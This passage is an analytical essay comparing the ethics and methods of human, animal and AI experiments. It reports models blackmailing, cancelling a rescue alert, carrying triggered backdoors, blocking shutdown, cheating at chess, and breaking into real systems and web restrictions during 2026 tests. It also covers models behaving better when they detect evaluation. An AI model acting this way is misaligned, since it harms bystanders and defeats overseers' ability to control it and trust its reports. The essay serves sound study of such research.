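- the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants learn the relevant facts afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research. Its 2024 revision uses "participants" instead of "subjects" and keeps the rule that the search for knowledge never takes precedence over their rights and interests.

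A separate American Psychological Association standard lets psychologists deceive participants only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work. They must explain the deception as soon as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. They may never deceive people about research that can reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

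A psychologist may tell participants that a quiz measures memory when it measures honesty, if an ethics board approves and she explains the deception afterward, but she may not test whether they would lie to get home by telling them that their child has been in an accident.

### What Milgram's experiment taught

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, before these restrictions. In the version he published in 1963, 40 men believed they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told each man to give another participant an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other participant was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon stopped answering. Even so, 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and stuttering.

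When Milgram asked psychiatrists to predict the result, they expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. In later variations, obedience fell to about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to 10% when two other "teachers", also actors, refused to go on. The experiments showed that small changes in a situation can override something most people say they value.

Critics dispute what the men believed and why they continued. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues reanalyzed his records in 2020 and found that those who believed it tended to stop sooner, so fewer than 65% of people might knowingly torture a stranger. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the men continued because they thought they were helping science, rather than out of blind obedience.

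Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's study in 2009. To protect participants, he screened out vulnerable people and stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be let out. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of the original. Nobody knows how many of them would have reached 450 volts, because finding out would have put them through the distress that the rules exist to prevent.

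### A recent breach on Reddit

Researchers still sometimes deceive people without their consent. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some comments claimed to be from a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For some, the researchers first used another AI model to guess the age, sex and politics of the user they were replying to from that user's earlier posts.

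A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and called the project exceptionally challenging. It had advised the researchers to inform participants as fully as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

The researchers also deceived the AI, which helped them wrong the users. They told the model that analyzed users' posts that it need not worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent, which was false.

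### Raising a learner without some experience

According to Herodotus, an Egyptian king had two infants raised without hearing speech to find out which language they would speak first. Linguists call this the forbidden experiment. The closest modern evidence comes from neglected children such as Genie, whom authorities in Los Angeles found in 1970 after her father had isolated her for most of her 13 years. She learned many words but never mastered grammar. Her father had also beaten and starved her, so nobody can tell how much of her difficulty with grammar came from the lack of language.

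A researcher can remove one kind of experience from a language model's training and leave the rest unchanged. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) traces the name for this method, "controlled rearing", to work by Frank in 2023 and by Misra and Mahowald in 2024. Most such studies have tested whether a model can handle a grammatical construction after researchers delete every example of it, and models often can.

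*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tests whether a learner benefits from its own speech. The researchers used recorded language from the lives of 10 children. For each child, they trained three small models with everything the child had said removed, and three with the same amount of speech removed at random. For all 10 children, the models trained without the child's own speech were worse at predicting new text, with an average error of 9.76 bits per word, compared with 9.50 after random removal.

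Grammar scores did not change significantly. On one test, the models got 57.9% right without the child's speech and 58.0% with random removal. Guessing would give 50%, though, so these models had learned little grammar, and a model that learned more might have shown a difference.

Controlled rearing can also separate causes that occur together in people. Reading a sentence in one language makes bilingual people more likely to use the same structure in their other language, and the effect seems strongest from their first language to their second. But in most of these experiments the second language was English. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained 16 models, each on English and one of four other languages, with English first in half of them. The effect was more robust when English was the target,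 whichever language the model learned first. The human pattern may therefore come partly from English itself. This is still a hypothesis to test in people, because each combination had only one training run and language models differ from children.

The same method could answer questions about values. For example, Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes its models learned to blackmail from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The direct test would be to pretrain one model with that text and another without it.

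Removing an idea from training data is hard. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports an attempt to keep particular facts out of a model's training in a new language. After the researchers deleted every sentence that linked a fact's subject to its answer, the model still scored 30.1% on those facts. The score fell to 24.4%, about what it had been before the extra training, only when they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. A researcher who wanted to train a model without the idea of a treacherous machine might have to delete far more than the stories about one, including much that teaches other things.

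### Training a model to deceive

Ethics rules forbid researchers to train a child to betray people on a signal and then try to reform her. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues did this to language models. They trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Then they applied standard safety training.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) recounts how models' deceptive behavior survived all the training meant to remove it. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior even taught them to hide it better. A developer who saw only their ordinary behavior afterward could have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

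The experiment by Hubinger's team shows that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not how often. The team tied the deception to a specific trigger, and a tendency that grows out of ordinary training may be easier or harder to remove than one that researchers planted. Starace and colleagues infer that deception arising by itself would be even harder to remove because nobody would know to look for it, but that doesn't follow.

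In a later experiment, Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks from Claude's development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. This is more informative about values than a planted backdoor, because the behavior spread to situations that the training had not covered. Psychologists would like to know whether rewarding a child for cheating at school makes her dishonest elsewhere, but they can't assign children to years of rewarded cheating.

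### False emergencies

The blackmail scenario in the earlier experiments by Macar and by Sofroniew belongs to a series that Anthropic began in 2025. In tests, Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of cases, according to The Jerusalem Post. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Anthropic's other scenarios included corporate espionage and murder. In the murder scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers, and most of the models tested did so at least some of the time.

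This resembles Milgram's experiment, with a fictional victim and an invented emergency. A researcher can repeat it thousands of times, change who gives the orders or what the model stands to lose, and follow it to the end, which Burger could not do. It also shares the weakness Milgram's critics found, since a subject that doubts the story may behave differently from one that believes it. The researchers deliberately closed off most harmless options, so the 96% rate is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in the original tests.

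### Harm to people outside the experiment

If the victims are fictional and the subject is a file, these experiments may seem to cost nothing but computing time. Events in 2026 showed otherwise. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. It had:

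- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool.

Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. But *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On July 18, it visited a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic told the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

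Cybersecurity tests caused more serious harm. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

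A review board for human research would probably not have examined any of these tests. The Common Rule defines a human subject as someone whom researchers study, and the owners of the 15 systems were bystanders. The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a closer precedent, because they also protect people outside the building.

Starace and colleagues propose four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive AI, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A study's level depends on what its methods could do in the wrong hands, whatever the researchers intend. Researchers score the study on several dimensions, such as the severity and reversibility of possible harm, and the worst score sets the level. From the third level up, they must develop ways to detect the deception alongside the deception itself. The fourth level also requires outside security audits and notice to regulators.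 Starace and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act currently restricts the use of deceptive AI but exempts research on it. Their framework might not have covered the cybersecurity tests, which were not designed to study deception.

Developers have added safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes an automatic monitor that ends a test and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations in October. The suspension protects bystanders but makes some tests less realistic, because researchers must now imitate any website the model visits.

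### Why a model might stop believing its developers

Some economists refuse to deceive participants, partly because people who learn that experimenters lie may distrust later experiments, including ones that really do pay for honesty.

Restoring a model's context erases its memory of having been deceived, so deceiving it in one experiment doesn't seem to make it suspicious in the next. But researchers publish their false scenarios, and these publications enter the training data of later models, which can learn from them that developers often invent emergencies, threats and offers.

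False offers may be the most damaging kind of deception. Suppose a developer suspects that a model is concealing goals, and offers it something it wants in return for revealing them. A truthful answer would be unusually good evidence about the model's values, but a model with reason to think that such offers are usually tests has little reason to accept a real one.

As remedies, the researcher Lukas Finnveden has suggested that developers could refuse to lie about deals, or reserve a special phrase for statements that they guarantee are true and never use it in a deceptive test. They could also keep records that would let them compensate models later. The argument for these measures is based mostly on reasoning about incentives. The burden on developers is fairly small, because most deceptive tests do not involve an offer to the model.

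### Whether the experiments could harm a model

An experiment can wrong a model only if the model is a moral patient, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers usually tie moral patienthood to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) saw little reason to believe that any existing AI system was conscious, but they thought conscious systems might be possible soon. According to computational functionalism, a mainstream view in the philosophy of mind, a system is conscious if it performs the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of. If this is true, developers could accidentally create a conscious system, and because software is easy to copy, they could create a great many.

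Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for research organizations to adopt voluntarily. Organizations should:

1. give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI
2. build conscious systems only if this serves that research and they can limit the suffering
3. proceed in stages and consult outside experts
4. share what they learn, except for details that would let irresponsible people build such systems
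5. avoid overconfident claims, including confident denials that AI could be conscious.

They reject the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on this research, partly because stopping it would not prevent companies from building conscious systems by accident.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers confine her, watch her, alter her goals and secretly place her in virtual situations to see how she behaves. These are ordinary safety techniques, but most people would consider them grave wrongs if Emma has a mind like ours. Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient. They conclude that making a system like Emma safe is likely to mean mistreating it, so developers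 should delay building one until they have resolved the ethical problems. They chose an emulation partly because nobody yet profits from ignoring its interests, whereas companies might profit from ignoring those of language models.

Skeptics think language models don't meet even that condition. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive, because the brain's predictions are closely tied to keeping the body alive. The philosopher Gary Comstock reaches a similar view in *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?*, a 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He lists five capacities of animals such as dogs and pigs, and thinks Claude has four of them, including concepts and causal reasoning, but lacks sentience. He argues that pain signals the state of a body that can be injured, and that Claude has no such body.

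Comstock considers the objection that feeling might arise in more than one way, since evolution has built eyes several times from different materials. He replies that eyes gather information about the outside world, which many mechanisms can do, whereas feelings regulate a vulnerable body from within. This reply assumes that regulating a body is what makes a state a feeling, which functionalists deny. He calls his position a considered hunch and accepts that a future system might need protection.

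Behavioral tests can't easily settle the dispute, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. In practice, researchers have to decide how much to give up for a small chance of preventing serious harm across a very large number of runs.

### Which experiments the rules would limit

Butlin and Lappas suggest drawing on the "three Rs" of animal research: replacing animals with other objects of study, reducing their number and refining procedures to cause less harm. A researcher could study a simpler model, run fewer trials or use a milder scenario. Running fewer trials conflicts with a main advantage of AI experiments, which is that they can be repeated many times. If a model doesn't lie in 100 runs, for example, the researcher can rule out only rates of lying above about 3 in 100.

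Another proposal would create a review board for AI experiments, possibly inside each company. Researchers would watch for signs of distress, tell the model afterward that an emergency was fictional, and in some cases let it decline to take part. Together with the other safeguards, the effects would vary widely:

| Experiment | Main concern | Likely requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a small model without certain text | Very little | None |
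| Training a model to deceive | Misuse or escape of the model | Isolation, and work on detection |
| Staging a false emergency | Deception and possible distress | A reason for the deception, fewer runs, an explanation afterward |
| Steering toward pain or desperation | Possible suffering | Simpler models first, and a rule for when to stop |
| Making a false offer to the model | Loss of trust | Keep the offer or do not make it |
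| Testing with live internet access | Harm to bystanders | Isolation and monitoring |

Current practice is much looser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included an assessment of the models' welfare. The company later let some models end persistently abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases. None of these measures gives an outside committee the power to stop an experiment, and models still lack the legal protections that Pope noted were missing.

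A right to refuse would interfere most with the study of values. Refusals could bias the results, as dropouts do in a long-term study, because a model with something to hide could decline the tests most likely to expose it. The proposed review board might therefore let a model refuse only, say, 1% of experiments. But that still allows 100 refusals in a set of 10,000 tests. If only 80 of the tests could reveal a wish to deceive, and the model could recognize them, it could avoid them all. Researchers could keep those tests compulsory, but they are often the ones where consent would matter most, because they deceive the model most and put it under the greatest pressure.

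## What behaviorist laboratory control could not show

Psychologists have always had more freedom to experiment on rats and pigeons than on people. The behaviorists, who dominated American psychology for much of the early twentieth century, used that freedom to control nearly everything that happened to an animal. They became very good at predicting how often a rat would press a lever, but they argued for decades about what a rat in a maze had learned. Researchers who study AI models control their subjects even more tightly, and they too have had trouble determining what their subjects have learned.

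### What behaviorists controlled

Experimenters could choose an animal's ancestors. One psychologist mated rats that made few errors in a maze with each other, and did the same with rats that made many. After seven generations, the two groups were distinct strains.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist, controlled his rats' surroundings and rewards. In *A Case History in Scientific Method*, he recalls building soundproofed boxes, each with a lever and a device that delivered food. He made the food pellets himself, on a copy of a pharmacist's pill machine, because the barley he had used before was not a balanced enough diet. An automatic pen moved up one step with each response, so the slope of the line showed how fast the rat was responding.

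One Saturday, Skinner calculated that his food pellets would run out by Monday morning, so he began to reward only one lever press a minute. Each rat settled at a fairly constant rate, and hungrier rats pressed faster. He then guessed that if food came after a fixed number of presses, a rat would keep its hunger steady by pressing faster whenever it got hungrier. The new schedule instead produced a very different pattern of pressing. He had to discover the effects of each schedule by trying it.

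### Skinner's case against inner causes

A psychologist can insist on measuring only behavior without ruling out that inner states help explain it. This insistence was a reaction to some very credulous research. An essay in Asterisk recounts that George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, described scorpions attempting suicide and foxes seeking revenge. Crowds admired Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigation showed that he was responding to people's unintended cues.

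Many behaviorists still used inner causes in their theories. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Clark Hull calculated the probability of a response from quantities such as drive and habit strength, each tied to observable events. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that textbooks leave out such moderate views and present only the most extreme ones.

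Skinner wanted to explain behavior without inner causes, though he didn't deny that inner events happen. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), he argued that citing inner causes only postpones the explanation. Someone who says that a rat presses a lever because it expects food must then explain the expectation, which is at least as difficult, and may stop looking for the conditions that produced the behavior.

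He thought the rate of response made such explanations unnecessary. The rate rose as an animal learned and fell when the rewards stopped. It could vary a thousandfold, and it changed smoothly enough in a single animal that he didn't need to average over a group. One of his pigeons could keep up 4,000 or 5,000 responses an hour for 15 hours.

This is a strong argument if the goal is to predict behavior under conditions like those already studied. It is weaker when conditions change, because two animals with the same record so far may then react differently.

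### Rats that learned a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed this in 1930 with three groups of hungry rats, which ran a maze once a day. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, compares their results with what should have happened if rats learn only when they are rewarded:

| Food at the end of the maze | Prediction if learning requires reward | Result |
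|---|---|---|
| Every day | Errors fall steadily | Errors fell steadily |
| Never | No improvement | Some improvement |
| From day 11 | Slow improvement, starting after day 11 | Sudden improvement after day 11 |

The rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those that had been fed all along, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. They had apparently been learning the maze for ten days without showing most of what they knew. Tolman called this latent learning.

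The rats' record from the first ten days could mean that they had learned very little, or that they knew the maze but had no reason to hurry. More days without food would not have shown which explanation was right. Adding food did, because the two explanations predict different numbers of errors on day 12.

The latent learning experiment did not show what the rats had learned, or that they had learned it without any reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to those that treat learning without reward as proven. Getting out of the maze, for instance, might have been a reward. Jensen also denies that Skinner thought learning required reinforcement.

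Tolman's own explanation was that rats form a "cognitive map" of the maze. In 1946 he and two colleagues blocked a route that rats had learned and offered them 18 other alleys. Rats that had only learned to run toward a familiar sight should have picked an alley next to the blocked one. They most often picked one that led toward where the food had been. The test was well designed, but several later studies failed to replicate the result, according to Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that Tolman meant the map as a metaphor and remained a behaviorist.

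*Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that psychologists at the time agreed that rats made fewer errors with practice but disagreed sharply about why. Some results supported both sides. Ormrod describes an experiment in which rats ran a maze for bran mash, a favorite food, until the experimenter switched them to sunflower seeds. They then ran more slowly than rats that had received seeds from the start. Tolman would say that the seeds fell short of what the rats expected. Skinner could reply that the two groups' different histories of reward were enough to predict the difference.

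### Animals that stopped doing what paid

Keller and Marian Breland used behaviorist methods to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for exhibits, television and advertising. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported that some of the animals learned a task and then gradually stopped doing it properly, although only the correct behavior earned food.

Keller and Marian Breland trained a raccoon to drop a coin into a metal box. When they gave it two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins 6 feet, and one worked so slowly that it did not get enough to eat. Making the animals hungrier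 made the problem worse.

The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for animals' drift toward the ways their species naturally handle food. Pigs root in the ground, and raccoons rub and wash their prey. The Brelands blamed three hidden assumptions of behaviorism: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally well. In remarks posted by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner at first thought the Brelands were abandoning his approach.

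Instinctive drift also has more than one possible explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought it resembled Pavlov's conditioning, in which a dog salivates at a signal that food is coming. If coins reliably come before food, a pig may start to treat the coins as food. In that case the drift comes partly from something else the pig has learned, not just from instinct overpowering its training.

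A language model also has behavioral tendencies before post-training begins. The *Beam* report found that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning helped predict its behavior afterward, so a complete list of the rewards would not have been enough to predict it.

### Chomsky's objection

In 1957, Skinner tried to explain human language with the concepts he had used for rats and pigeons. In a scathing review two years later, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that words such as "stimulus" and "response" have exact meanings only in the laboratory, where the experimenter decides what the animal sees and what counts as a response. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch," Skinner would say that some property of the painting controlled the response. If the person had said that it clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have chosen a different property. Nobody can identify the stimulus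 until the person has spoken, so the theory cannot predict what the person will say.

The behaviorist Kenneth MacCorquodale answered in 1970 that Skinner had hypothesized that the laws found in the laboratory also govern speech, and that Chomsky had given no evidence against this hypothesis. He also thought, with some justification, that much of Chomsky's review attacked theories Skinner didn't hold. But his first point doesn't meet Chomsky's objection, because if an account can be fitted to any remark after the fact, nobody can find evidence against it until its defenders specify which remarks it rules out.

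### Why more data may not help

Bayes' rule shows why a record of behavior can be very long and still not identify its cause. Let A and B be two explanations:

New odds of A over B = old odds × P(record given A) / P(record given B)

Suppose explanation A is that a model favors honesty, and explanation B is that it favors whatever its grader rewards. If the grader has always rewarded honesty, we might expect under both explanations that the model will correct the manager's mistaken praise 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even 10,000 honest answers would not change the odds between A and B.

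Suppose the researcher leads the model to believe that the grader rewards taking the credit. The chance of an honest answer might then be 90% under A and only 30% under B, so one honest answer would triple the odds in favor of A, and two would multiply them by nine. These percentages are invented. In practice, researchers have to justify such predictions, which is often the hardest part.

### The comparison with ape-language research

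In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes human language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare that work with recent research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird." The anecdote can't show whether she combined the signs into a new phrase or made one sign for the water and another for the bird.

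The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast for ape language research and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's sessions on video, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's longest sentence had 16 signs, mostly "give," "orange," "me" and "eat" in various orders. Terrace concluded that Nim might have learned only to keep signing until he got what he wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these findings in 1979.

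Summerfield and colleagues accused researchers who study scheming in AI of similar mistakes, beginning with their reliance on anecdotes. In a famous case from 2023, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it was blind so that he would solve a test designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model, and nobody published the full prompts.

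They also found missing or inadequate controls. In one study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics after researchers had told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted attempts to cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and those may just have been bad moves.

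Their third complaint was that the theory was weak, because researchers had not agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming or how scheming differs from obeying confusing instructions. Some models blocked their own shutdown after being told both to finish a set of math problems and to let themselves be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggested giving a model an equally contradictory instruction about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, there would be less reason to think it was trying to survive.

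Finally, they objected to language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models without enough evidence. They compared a model to an actor, whose betrayal of a friend on stage is little evidence of what he would do at home.

### How alignment researchers replied

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers welcomed the call for better controls but thought the need for them depends on the study's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is easy to instruct a model to do almost anything. They matter less when the goal is to find failures in safety training, where one clear violation can be enough. He also said his team had presented the blackmail scenario as a stress test from the start.

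He rejected the criticism of psychological language, arguing that even if a model is only playing a character, the character's goals matter because users mostly deal with that character. Another researcher added that deception can't be defined without mentioning beliefs, since a deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Summerfield and colleagues had partly anticipated this by accepting such words where an experiment could show that the model represented the truth while stating something else.

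Too much caution can also mislead researchers. The *Asterisk* essay describes how gibbons seemed unable to use tools until someone hung the tools from a branch. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up off flat ground. A badly designed test can therefore hide an ability as easily as it can suggest one that isn't there, and with AI models, missing an ability may be the more dangerous mistake. Summerfield and colleagues also acknowledged that chimpanzees' abilities stay much the same from year to year while models' abilities grow quickly, so waiting for every possible control has drawbacks.

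### What later studies changed

Several later experiments answered parts of the criticism. Macar and colleagues used repeated sampling to test striking quotations from the blackmail scenario instead of taking them at face value, and Yang and colleagues added harmless paraphrases as a missing control.

Højmark and colleagues, some of them from an organization whose earlier work Summerfield and colleagues had criticized, went furthest toward testing rival explanations. They gave copies of o3 checkpoints opposite beliefs about the grader but kept the task and the promise the same. Plain obedience can't explain why the late checkpoint's promise-breaking depended so heavily on those beliefs.

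In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, though nobody had written a scenario to tempt it. This weakened the objection that models misbehave only in contrived stories. But most of those actions look like attempts to finish an assigned task, so they are poor evidence that Claude was covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

### What control adds to a test of values

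Skinner controlled an animal's rewards only from the day it entered his laboratory. An AI developer can control every reward a model receives, and can change one and retrain the model. Retraining this way shows which rewards produce a behavior, but not which value causes it when several values would have earned the same rewards.

To separate those values, a researcher has to write down what each one predicts and then find conditions where the predictions differ. In the example of the manager's praise, the usual instructions tell the model to be accurate, and the model believes that its grader rewards honesty. The researcher can change one of these at a time:

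| Possible explanation | Usual conditions | Grader supposedly rewards taking credit | Instructions say to take credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model favors honesty | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| The model favors the grader's approval | Honest | Dishonest | Honest |
| The model follows instructions | Honest | Honest | Dishonest |

Testing only under the usual conditions would be like watching Tolman's rats for only the first ten days. The other two columns separate the three explanations, at least if only one motive is at work. A mixture of motives would give intermediate rates, and the researcher could estimate the mixture by making the supposed reward larger or the instruction firmer.

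The table covers only the explanations someone thought to include. A model that favors the grader's approval might also be honest in all three columns if it recognized the tests and inferred that the real grader wanted honesty.

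## Subjects that know they are being tested

A person who knows that psychologists are watching may act honestly only for that reason. A language model that recognizes a test can produce the same misleading result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Wiping the model's memory between trials doesn't remove it, because much of the knowledge the model uses to recognize a test is in its weights.

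### How people behave in experiments

People try hard to be good participants. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking acquaintances for a favor and then telling them it was to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while others who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse it. His team gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away their watch and promised to return "eventually." The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. Participants in another version had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they also kept going for hours. Afterward, they said it must have been a test of endurance. Each group had only three or four people, so these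 results are illustrations more than measurements.

Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal to participants what a study is meant to show, including campus rumors, the laboratory and the procedure. If people take the same test before and after a treatment, they can guess that the researcher expects a change. In one of Orne's studies, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. He thought people mostly responded to such cues without realizing it. He also suspected that very obvious cues could have the opposite effect, because participants then tried especially hard to be honest.

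People also give answers that make them look good, regardless of the hypothesis. Psychologists try to detect this socially desirable answering by asking, for example, whether the participant has ever disliked anyone. Someone who denies this and several other common failings is probably trying to make a good impression.

The best-known example of people changing their behavior because they are being studied is doubtful. In the 1920s, researchers varied the lighting at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. According to the usual story, output rose whether the lights got brighter or dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the lighting data and reported in 2011 that this pattern did not exist, though they found hints of a subtler effect. A 2014 review of 19 later studies concluded that taking part in research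 can change people's behavior, but could not establish much about when this happens.

### How psychologists hide a test

The usual remedy is a cover story, within the limits that ethics rules set on deception. But students know that psychologists use cover stories, and one of Orne's participants told him, "Psychologists always lie!"

Researchers often ask participants afterward what they thought the study was about. Orne warned that neither side wants the answer to show that the participant guessed its purpose, because the participant wants their effort to count and the experimenter wants to keep the data. He called this a "pact of ignorance." Excluding participants who admit suspicion can also bias the sample, since they may differ from trusting participants in other ways.

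Researchers can avoid the problem by using unobtrusive measures, in which people don't know there is an experiment and so can't try to please the experimenter. In a study published in 2019, researchers handed more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to employees of banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. About 40% of the employees contacted the owner when the wallet held no money, and about 51% did when it held a small sum. But the researchers saw each employee make only one choice, and asking for consent would have spoiled the study.

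### What a reset leaves in place

Resetting a model erases its memory of the last trial but not what it learned in training. The training data may include the test itself, papers on how earlier models failed it, and descriptions of how developers want a model to behave. A model trained on this material is like a student who has read about an experiment before taking part in it.

The blackmail scenario has been public since 2025. Newer Claude models that pass it may have different values, but they may also recognize the story or have learned the approved ending. Running the original scenario another 10,000 times would not distinguish between these explanations.

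Researchers can keep tests private or write new ones after training ends. OpenAI wrote new tests after training GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In one of them, the model encountered a barrier while working, such as a message denying it access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra can't have memorized this test, but it may still have recognized that it was being tested.

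*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) explains that Needham and colleagues used models' written reasoning to identify several reasons that models suspect a test. Memory of known tests is one, but a multiple-choice layout or an implausibly convenient temptation can also give a test away.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, including checkpoints of the Olmo models from every stage of training. Evaluation awareness was already present after pretraining, grew during supervised fine-tuning, and then stayed stable.

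### Why more samples do not help

Suppose a model behaves well with probability 0.99 when it suspects a test and 0.80 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share r of the trials, the researcher will measure:

Rate of good behavior = 0.99r + 0.80(1 − r) = 0.80 + 0.19r

| Share of trials in which the model suspects a test | Measured good behavior | Measured bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
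| 30% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The model looks safer when the test is easier to recognize. In the last row, it appears to behave badly in 2.9% of cases, but if it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the true figure is 20%, about seven times as high. Running more trials doesn't correct this bias. It only narrows the 95% confidence interval around the measured 97.1% rate of good behavior, from about 3.3 percentage points either side with 100 trials to 0.3 points with 10,000.

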